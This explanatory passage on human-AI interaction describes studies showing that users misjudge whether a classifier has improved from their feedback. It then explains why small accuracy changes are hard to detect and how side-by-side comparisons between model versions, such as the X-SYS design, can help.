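People are poor judges of whether a system has improved. In both text experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, participants thought the classifier became more accurate from the first round to the last, although it was right 80 percent of the time throughout. Even those who gave no feedback thought so. In the experiment with faces, where accuracy was also constant, participants thought it fell.

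Some people expect a classifier to improve even when they have given it no feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues showed participants an email that the weak classifier had got wrong and asked how it would label the same email now. Of those who had given feedback, 82 percent expected it to be right, as did 53 percent of those who had given none. One person in the no-feedback group wrote that such programs "get better as they function", and only 13 percent of the group recognised in their written comments that the classifier had nothing to learn from.

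Large changes in accuracy are easier to notice. In the 2020 experiment, people could tell whether accuracy had risen or fallen by 20 points, but they were worse at judging whether their corrections had contributed to the change. Those who saw the system get worse were not significantly less convinced that it used their corrections properly than those who saw it improve.

Smaller changes are almost impossible to detect from ordinary use. If a correction raises accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, the expected number of mistakes in 30 images falls from 6 to 4.5. Chance alone would typically change the number by about two from one set of 30 to another.

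A developer can run the old and new versions of a model on the same images and show which answers changed, so users don't have to rely on their impressions. This requires a record of which version produced which answer. In *X-SYS*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) describe a design for explanation systems that keeps such records, along with the data and settings behind each explanation and the user's actions. They implemented it in SemanticLens, a tool for searching and steering the internal representations of vision-language models.

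For the drying street, a useful comparison would include photographs the user had not corrected, some with closed umbrellas on other wet streets and some with open umbrellas in a downpour. If the model now gets more of the closed-umbrella photographs right and still recognises the rain in the others, the user has good reason to trust it more. If only its answer about the original photograph has changed, the user should keep checking.
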